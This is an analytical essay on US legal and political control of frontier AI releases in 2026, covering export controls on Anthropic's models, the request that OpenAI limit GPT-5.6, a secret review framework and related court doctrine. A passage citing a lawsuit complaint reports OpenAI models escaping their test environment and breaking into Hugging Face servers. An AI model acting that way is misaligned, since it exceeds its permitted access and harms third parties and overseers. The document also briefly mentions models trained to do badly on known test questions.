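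The House of Representatives evidently thought that existing export control law did not cover remote access. On 12 January 2026, it passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if the secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, 2026). If he was right, Lutnick used a power in June that Congress had not yet granted.

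The government has two answers. First, courts are usually wary of inferring what an existing law means from a bill that Congress has not enacted. Second, Gabe Amo, another supporter of the bill, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room for the view that the bill would clarify an existing power. Commerce has kept moving in this direction. In November, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discussed a new regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing. But renting a powerful computer is different from asking a model a question, so a rule about one doesn't settle whether Commerce can restrict the other.

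### Rozenshtein's alternative

Rozenshtein thought export controls most clearly fit a model's weights, but that the definition of "technology" arguably covered individual answers too. The Export Administration Regulations already cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user information necessary to develop or use such software, that answer may be technology. There would then be no dispute about whether the technology was released, because the user plainly receives the answer.

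The theory creates a problem for the government because most answers are harmless. A recipe or a contract summary is not information for a cyberattack, so the government would need to justify a ban on all foreign access as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep the controlled answers from getting out. The legal question would then depend partly on the quality of the classifiers, and stronger classifiers could remove the reason for the ban. This argument fits the way the dispute ended better than Lutnick's stated theory does.

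But Lutnick did not write the letter that way. Harvard Law Review objects that it imposed a licence requirement on the models without mentioning individual outputs or identifying the controlled items they might help to develop. Answers the model has not yet written may also amount only to potential access. And the theory would be hard to apply to Amazon's finding as Anthropic describes it, because information about already public flaws may fall outside the EAR.

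### Why every foreign national?

Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use.

The government could argue that a narrower rule would be easy to evade. A Russian officer can open an account in Canada or borrow one from a student in Ohio, and section 744.22(b) expressly covers "diversion". That would justify some controls outside the listed countries, but it is harder to see why it would justify cutting off the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Section 4817 also requires the secretary to consider lists of restricted countries and the likely users when setting the level of control. When Lutnick lifted the restrictions,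 he did not require Anthropic to check anyone's nationality, which suggests Commerce could accept a less drastic measure.

BIS had other tools. According to the 2009 opinion, its rules on "US persons" can restrict a service even when nothing is exported, if the provider knows the service will directly assist work on missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) implemented ECRA's controls on Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence. Rules about services suit a hosted model better than rules about shipping an item, but a knowledge requirement would make them much narrower than Lutnick's letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know which models BIS was concerned about.

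Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but Harvard Law Review considers the act an even weaker legal basis for stopping Fable 5, partly because it exempts informational materials.

### What a court could review

A company challenging a sudden federal order would usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It could argue that the agency skipped public comment, ignored the evidence or changed its position without explanation. Lutnick's letter looks vulnerable on all three grounds.

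Congress exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with limited exceptions (50 U.S.C. 4821(a)). One exception concerns civil penalties, so Anthropic could have secured a formal hearing by keeping Fable 5 online and waiting for Commerce to seek a fine, but it would also have risked criminal charges.

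The exemption is older than ECRA. The National Academies described an earlier export statute as the only major one of its kind to exempt Commerce's actions from APA review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, examined the problem in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991). Congress nevertheless included the exemption in ECRA in 2018.

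A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, for instance by denying it due process or restricting protected speech, or that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power that Congress gave them. Ultra vires claims are difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions, and the federal appeals court in Washington held that ECRA barred its APA claims. For the ultra vires claim, the court required the company to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and specific statutory command, and it refused to block the restrictions.

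That standard changes which objections to the Fable 5 letter matter most. Commerce's interpretation of "release" may be its weakest argument on the merits, but a judge could find the word ambiguous enough that the department had not plainly broken the law. The requirement to identify a technology before imposing interim controls and the ban on controlling informational materials are more specific. Even objections based on those rules would only defeat Commerce's reliance on section 4817, and the department could still rely on section 744.22(b).

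The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules also allow an internal appeal to the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, but he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his boss.

### Legion's lawsuit

A lawsuit by one of Anthropic's customers might have tested the letter. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside. Legion also planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement during the case.

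Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the emergency powers act, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also raised the exception for informational materials. Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

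Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The firm also wrote the settlement analysis cited earlier, so neither source is neutral. The dismissal left no ruling on any of Legion's arguments.

Legion could have tried to continue its case, since Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the licence requirement and courts sometimes hear cases about conduct that the government may repeat. But an agency can end an export case, even at a late stage, by reversing its decision. In 2007 the State Department told an exporter in the middle of an appeal that it would end its policy of denying the exporter's licence applications. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and erased the lower court's judgment.

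### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public process for emerging technologies and, if not, why it could skip that process. They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and any comparisons with other models. Other questions were whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first and who would decide when to restore access. The members requested a reply by 26 June.

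Commerce does not appear to have published a legal theory of why answering a prompt is an export. Kessler addressed a few related points at the House hearing on 14 July, but he did not set out such a theory. When asked whether the administration would establish public rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

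On 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators were still asking for the legal basis. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked whether Commerce would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and what notice and chance to appeal a company would get. They also asked which law officials rely on when they ask a developer to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative.

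### The value of an untested power

The threat of export controls had already worked before June. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered imposing them over the South Korean telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, but held off once Anthropic revoked that access.

A developer may give in even if its lawyers expect to win. Suppose it loses $10 million for every day its model is offline. It could settle in 18 days by adding a stricter classifier, which would cost $180 million plus any sales lost because of the classifier. Or it could sue and have a 70% chance of an injunction after 60 days, which would cost $600 million even if it won. Better legal arguments would improve its chance of winning, but most of the cost comes from waiting.

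The government also has reasons to avoid a ruling. If a court held that answering a prompt is not an export, BIS could not use this method against any developer of a hosted model. Until a court rules, officials can raise the possibility of using it with all of them. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers had now seen that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignored the order's process.

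## How have new models been cleared for release since June 2026?

In late June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back most of the launch of a competing model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and no agency issued an order. Outsiders can reconstruct that release in some detail. In August, officials finished a framework for reviewing later models but did not publish it, so public information about those releases comes mostly from anonymous remarks and short company notices.

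### OpenAI's limited launch

GPT-5.6 came in three versions, the most capable called Sol. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month before the launch, including in chief executive Sam Altman's meetings with the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

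On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. Axios, relying on one source, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch in advance. The White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos Preview that spring, but Anthropic had already given that model to its first users.

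TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report that administration officials believed a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its launch announcement of 26 June, confirms that the company limited the launch at the government's request. It does not name the offices that made the request or give their reasons.

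The accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could just mean that it sent officials the names. Axios reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies on the list. TechSpot relayed a report that Altman told his staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Government approval seems more likely than notification alone, because OpenAI's staff needed to know whether they could add customers themselves, and Altman had little reason to exaggerate the restriction to them.

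OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits as a short-term step and called them "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". By then, a model from one of its main competitors had been offline for two weeks.

Officials had reason to be interested in GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI judged that Sol remained below the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

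OpenAI had also built substantial safeguards before the preview began. Classifiers check the model's answers as it writes them, and in higher-risk cases the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of one AI chip running for more than 700,000 hours.

During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three versions would be released publicly on Thursday 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) mentions no safeguard that OpenAI had to add first. Based on the public evidence, officials changed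 who could use GPT-5.6 and when, whereas Anthropic also had to change its product.

A White House official disputed that the government had approved the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios. On this account, companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is legally correct, since no rule forbade the launch. It is also compatible with OpenAI's account, because the official did not deny that the government had asked for limits. But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly described his department's work on Fable 5 as analysing and approving it.

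### The request and the order compared

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The two cases overlapped in time, which makes them easier to compare.

| | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Two White House offices, according to one unnamed source | The Commerce Secretary, in a signed letter |
| When | Before the launch | Three days after the launch |
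| What they wanted | A launch limited at first to selected partners | A licence before any foreign person or destination could receive either model |
| Legal authority | None that OpenAI or the White House named | Export control law |
| Stated penalty for refusing | None | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Who had access on 26 June | About 20 companies | More than 100 US organisations for Mythos 5, nobody outside Anthropic for Fable 5 |
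| How long the limits lasted | 13 days, to the announced launch on 9 July | 18 days, to the withdrawal of the controls on 30 June |
| How they ended | A green light, according to a source; the White House denied giving one | A second signed letter |

On 26 June, the government was therefore involved in choosing the users of two competing models, Mythos 5 through an annex to an export control letter and OpenAI's model through a list that the company shared with it. The list under the government's request to OpenAI was much shorter than the one under the export control order, even though OpenAI's model had safeguards and Mythos 5 lacked the cyber classifiers of Fable 5. Legal force is evidently not the only thing that determines how restrictive a measure is.

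The request to OpenAI probably did less commercial damage than the order to Anthropic. OpenAI delayed a product that few customers had begun to rely on, while Anthropic switched off one that customers were already using in their work. But the order produced letters that cited a legal authority, which lawyers could publicly critique. The White House published no equivalent document for GPT-5.6. A business left out of the preview could not have known whether OpenAI had omitted it from the list or an official had objected.

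### The unpublished framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials until 1 August to produce a framework, which OpenAI had hoped would provide a repeatable process. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the test of cyber capabilities but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. The official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it "to everyone" just because it was unclassified.

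Officials went through the text with companies at the White House the next day. Most of what the public knows about the text comes from people briefed on that meeting. The fullest account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

| Question | The order and official statements | Press accounts, mostly from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
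| Who reviews them? | The NSA, CISA and the Treasury develop the benchmark, and the NSA's director sets the threshold | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| What do they review? | Cyber capabilities | A model as close to launch-ready as possible |
| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days, before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days, before release |
| Who has joined? | The government is talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The companies at the meeting of 4 August agreed to it |
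| What happens to a company that declines? | The order sets no penalty | No account mentions a penalty |

The two descriptions of which models are covered do not match. The order covers models based on their score on a test, while the reported definition depends on phrases that, according to Nolan's source, nobody has clearly defined. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites a source who said the government was basically telling developers "you know what I mean". The companies may not have seen the classified threshold. But if the source is right, a developer that wants to stay on good terms with officials has a reason to submit any model that might count.

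Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the White House left open models out of the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the text explicitly says it does not restrict open models after their release. This avoids promising something the government could not enforce, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. For the same reason, testing before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can still change the classifier or switch the model off if officials find a problem after launch.

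A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach the Chinese open models that worry Washington. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for them. American developers of open models disagree about how exclusion from the scheme affects their business. Some observers think it gives them an advantage because they face fewer hurdles than the leading developers, but some open-model developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

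Reviewing models close to launch helps officials judge safeguards, because developers often finish the classifiers late and officials can test what the public will get. But companies use their models internally for weeks or months before launch, and a review just before launch comes too late to prevent accidents during that period. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the framework, describes one such accident in July, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

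The framework may affect how developers use their own models internally. Submitted models reportedly go into high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to suggest that a developer's own staff might have less access to their model during the review. If so, the 30 days would hinder a company's research as well as delay its launch, because the leading developers use their newest models in their own research. But the phrase could refer only to the copy that the government is testing.

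It also remained unclear who would do the testing. A month after the briefing, sources told Axios that they still did not know how to approach the government for a review or which officials would see their models. CISA, one of the agencies the order puts in charge of the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, so it is the obvious candidate to test later models, but the order does not assign it that role.

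No company has published an agreement to the framework. Nolan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the August meeting and reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft as a participant. However, Axios described a staff-level meeting to review the text, and the attendees may not have had the authority to commit their employers. None of these accounts mentions a signature.

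The White House official who denied giving OpenAI a green light also called all testing and meetings voluntary. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Over the summer, the head of the export control bureau told Congress that developers had now seen the tools he could use, which suggests that companies that decline could face more than official displeasure.

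Officials have since made at least one demand that sounds mandatory. In September, Axios reported that the framework had no standard for reporting incidents publicly. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report does not mention a law requiring this or a penalty for failing to comply.

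### Attempts to see the text

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sued on 1 September after receiving nothing. The group argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

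The complaint is one side's account, and it relies on "information and belief" for some important allegations, including that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit GPT-5.6. It is more useful as a record of what the government has not disclosed. According to the complaint, Congress had not seen the framework either, and no agency had named a statute that authorises it. On 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four colleagues sent their own questions about the legal basis for officials' requests.

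The lawsuit quickly drew a first response of 132 pages from the White House science office, with nearly everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, The Information reported.

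Pressure to publish the framework also came from outside the court case. By 9 September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

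Officials have a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret. An attacker who knew which hacking tasks a model had failed would learn where its help was unreliable, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. But the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that this justifies targeted restrictions on sensitive details, and that officials could safely publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Cato's distinction seems right, because a company can use the 30-day limit on reviews to plan its launch without learning anything about the test.

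Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could comment on it and then prepare for a process whose terms they knew. A smaller developer whose next model might qualify would have to ask the government or its competitors what the framework requires.

### Who controls the testers

CAISI could have made up for some of this by publishing its results. But in the week after Trump signed the executive order, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. If CAISI had been free to publish, the public might not have had to rely on Anthropic for CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards.

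The same director's office has been involved in nearly every stage since. It reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and it withheld documents about the framework. Senior CAISI officials were also reportedly due to start answering partly to Cairncross. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, reported that the White House arrangement was informal and had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

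Putting the testers closer to the people who negotiate with companies could speed up reviews and give developers a single office to call, but it also creates a conflict. Suppose the White House asks the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to delay its release, and CAISI then concludes that the model is safe to release. If the testers report to the office that requested the delay and can't publish their findings, outsiders would have no way to learn that they disagreed.

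### The British testers

Until September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute provided a partly independent check, because leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which carried Reuters' account, attributes the report to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request again came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

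The senior official's reasons were that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The British institute had tested Fable 5 before its release in June, so that claim is plausible only if the policy concerns who gets access first.

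The request fits the executive order's wording, which puts the government ahead of "other trusted partners", a group that could include a foreign testing institute. But the order only invites developers to follow that sequence, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments would qualify.

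If the British institute can test a model only after American officials finish, the developer may skip the British test. Suppose the Americans take 30 days to test Heron and the institute needs 20. The developer could launch after 30 days if both tested at once, but would have to wait 50 if they tested in turn, which a company racing its rivals may not want to do. Skipping the test could be a significant loss, because the institute has been unusually good at breaking safeguards, as its quick jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed.

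By the time of Politico's report, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, its newest model with reduced safeguards, from the institute. It wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as part of a pattern because Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, but Politico's sources did not establish whether it withheld Mythos 5.1 for that reason.

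On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times noted that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters' questions. The reversal came less than three weeks after the first report of the decision. As far as the public record shows, the policy rested only on a request, so officials could change it without publishing anything.

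### Releases since the summer

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best evidence of how access has changed. In June, Lutnick's annex listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Lutnick had withdrawn that licence requirement by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, but the company still limited the model to US organisations and wrote that it was coordinating with the government to expand access. The limit therefore probably came from an understanding with officials rather than an order.

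Later, Anthropic let security teams apply for the advanced cyber capabilities of Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as available to organisations that the company has vetted in this way. At least formally, an application process run by Anthropic has replaced a government list as the way users are chosen, though officials may still have a say in who passes.

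The evidence that the government reviewed the autumn's other leading models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2) is mostly indirect. All three developers had testing agreements with CAISI, and the unnamed senior official's remark about "every new frontier model" would cover these releases if the policy continued. But the remark is too general to show how long any review lasted, whether testers examined safeguards or only capabilities, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

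The UK institute's December results on both Astra models show that it had access to them by then. This fits the reported reversal in October, but it does not show whether the institute saw either model before the public did.

Launch dates are poor evidence of government influence, because developers often finish a model weeks before releasing it and may wait for more computing capacity, a repaired classifier or a better time to announce it. OpenAI disclosed the reason for its delay in June. If it had moved the launch of GPT-5.6 by two weeks without explanation, customers could not have known whether the cause was a White House request or an engineering problem.

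## When does US law treat a government request as an order?

American courts can treat a government request as an order under two doctrines. The First Amendment bars officials from using threats to suppress speech. Under administrative law, an agency can't avoid judicial review by labelling a binding decision as guidance. Both doctrines have limits that would make it hard to challenge the White House's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6, at least on the public facts.

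### Threats against speech

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission's scheme was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission could not ban a book or punish anyone. In the late 1950s, the commission began sending book distributors lists of titles that it considered unfit for young readers. The notices thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and mentioned that the commission recommended obscenity prosecutions and that the police had the lists. One distributor, who received at least 35 notices, withdrew the listed books, and a police officer usually came by to ask what he had done. The state argued that distributors were free to ignore the notices, but the Court reasoned that people don't lightly disregard an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

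*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an official with much more direct power, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, which oversees insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten to use their power against its business partners to punish or suppress its speech. This applied even though some of the NRA-endorsed insurance was illegal and Vullo could lawfully have acted against it.

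To distinguish persuasion from a threat, the Court discussed four factors that lower courts use:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- the official's authority over the company;
- whether the company understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

No single factor decides a case. Suppose an official phones Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, and says the government would be more comfortable if Larkfield waited a month to release its model Heron. That is probably persuasion. If the official adds that the Commerce Department has a letter ready in case Larkfield launches on Tuesday, the call is much closer to a threat, even if the official is polite.

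A plaintiff also has to prove that the pressure caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's campaign to get platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had no standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that lets a court hear a case, so it did not decide whether the campaign was coercive. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials were behind particular removals. Because they wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials were likely to cause more removals soon.

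### Is releasing a model speech?

These cases protect speech, so a developer relying on them would first have to show that the government had interfered with speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

The argument for First Amendment protection begins with a case about computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal court in California agreed that the source code was speech. An appeals panel upheld the ruling in 1999, but the appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so that opinion isn't binding. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from the case that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. People write algorithms partly to explain ideas to other people, while the weights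 are numbers that only a machine can use.

The weights of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 stayed on their developers' servers, so the more relevant question is whether the models' answers are speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a model, much as it protects text written with any other tool, though the model has no speech rights of its own. A developer could add that the government restricts a model because of what its answers contain.

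The government could reply that working exploit code is dangerous because of what it does when run, regardless of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted a similar argument and upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but applied a more lenient test because the order targeted the program's function. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

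The First Amendment might also protect a developer's choice of safeguards. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. Deciding which questions a model will refuse also involves judgments about what is worth saying. However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ where a company leaves the choice to an AI system. A classifier that blocks malware also seems closer to a security measure than to an expression of opinion. A developer would probably have a strong claim if officials demanded that its model avoid a political opinion, but a weak one if they demanded that it refuse to write ransomware.

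Even if releasing a model is speech, the government might be able to require approval first. Courts are usually hostile to such a "prior restraint", but *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) allowed film licensing if the censor decided quickly, went to court to defend a refusal and bore the burden of proof there. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system for AI models as an administrative prior restraint with similar procedural safeguards, though they think Congress would have to authorise it. An informal request has no such safeguards, so if a court found that the request to OpenAI was a coercive restraint on speech, the government might have more trouble defending it than a licensing statute.

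### Statements that bind in practice

A company that can't show interference with speech may still have a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which normally lets courts review only "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

Formally advisory documents can meet both conditions. In *Bennett*, ranchers and irrigation districts that used water from a federal project in Oregon and California challenged an opinion issued by the Fish and Wildlife Service. The Service had concluded that the project threatened two endangered fish and advised the agency running it to keep the reservoirs above a minimum level. The agency could legally reject the advice, but it and its staff would then risk penalties if fish died. Following the advice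 would protect them from those penalties. The Supreme Court held that the opinion was final action because it changed the agency's legal position.

Three years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued guidance telling state officials when to demand more monitoring of emissions from power plants and factories. The document ended with a standard disclaimer that it was only guidance, not final action. The court looked at how the EPA used it, and said a document is binding for practical purposes if an agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe they must comply to get permits. The court set the guidance aside because the EPA had skipped public comment.

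That reasoning would help a developer who believed that a voluntary framework had become a licence, but later decisions have narrowed it:

- In *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA* (2006), the same court held that guidelines on regional car recalls were not final, even though carmakers followed them. Compliance in practice was not a legal consequence.
- In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), it held that companies could not yet challenge EPA guidance on permits for coal mines. The most important factor was the document's actual legal effect, and state officials were free to ignore it.
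- In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2019), it held that whether a statement is final and whether it needed public comment are separate questions. A company therefore can't prove finality just by showing that the agency should have asked for comments.

The Supreme Court has continued to call the test "pragmatic", most notably in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). The Court let a peat-mining company challenge an official finding that its land contained protected waters, without first risking penalties by digging. But the finding also had a legal effect, because it denied the company five years of protection from government lawsuits.

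A recent ruling applied the test to a social media post. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) nevertheless treated the post as final agency action because it came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and left no room for exceptions. The Pentagon could also have enforced it by quietly giving future contracts to other companies. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that review for lack of authority would be pointless if an agency could avoid it by pointing out that it had no authority to act.

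### The request to OpenAI

The public record of the request to hold back GPT-5.6 leaves out much of what a court would need to classify it.

| What a court would need to know | What is public | Why it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | No text; press accounts and OpenAI describe a request | A mention of export controls as the alternative would support a claim of coercion |
| Who asked, and with what power | Two White House offices, according to one source | Neither issues export licences, but the Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute anyone either |
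| What OpenAI expected if it refused | OpenAI called the limits the best path to a wider release | Internal messages might show fear of a letter like Anthropic's |
| What OpenAI would have done without the request | It had thought that it might have to stagger the launch | If it would have waited anyway, the request caused less harm |
| Who chose the early customers | Accounts conflict | A power to reject customers one by one would resemble a permit system |
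| The government's purpose | Security, according to press accounts | The coercion cases concern efforts to punish or suppress speech |

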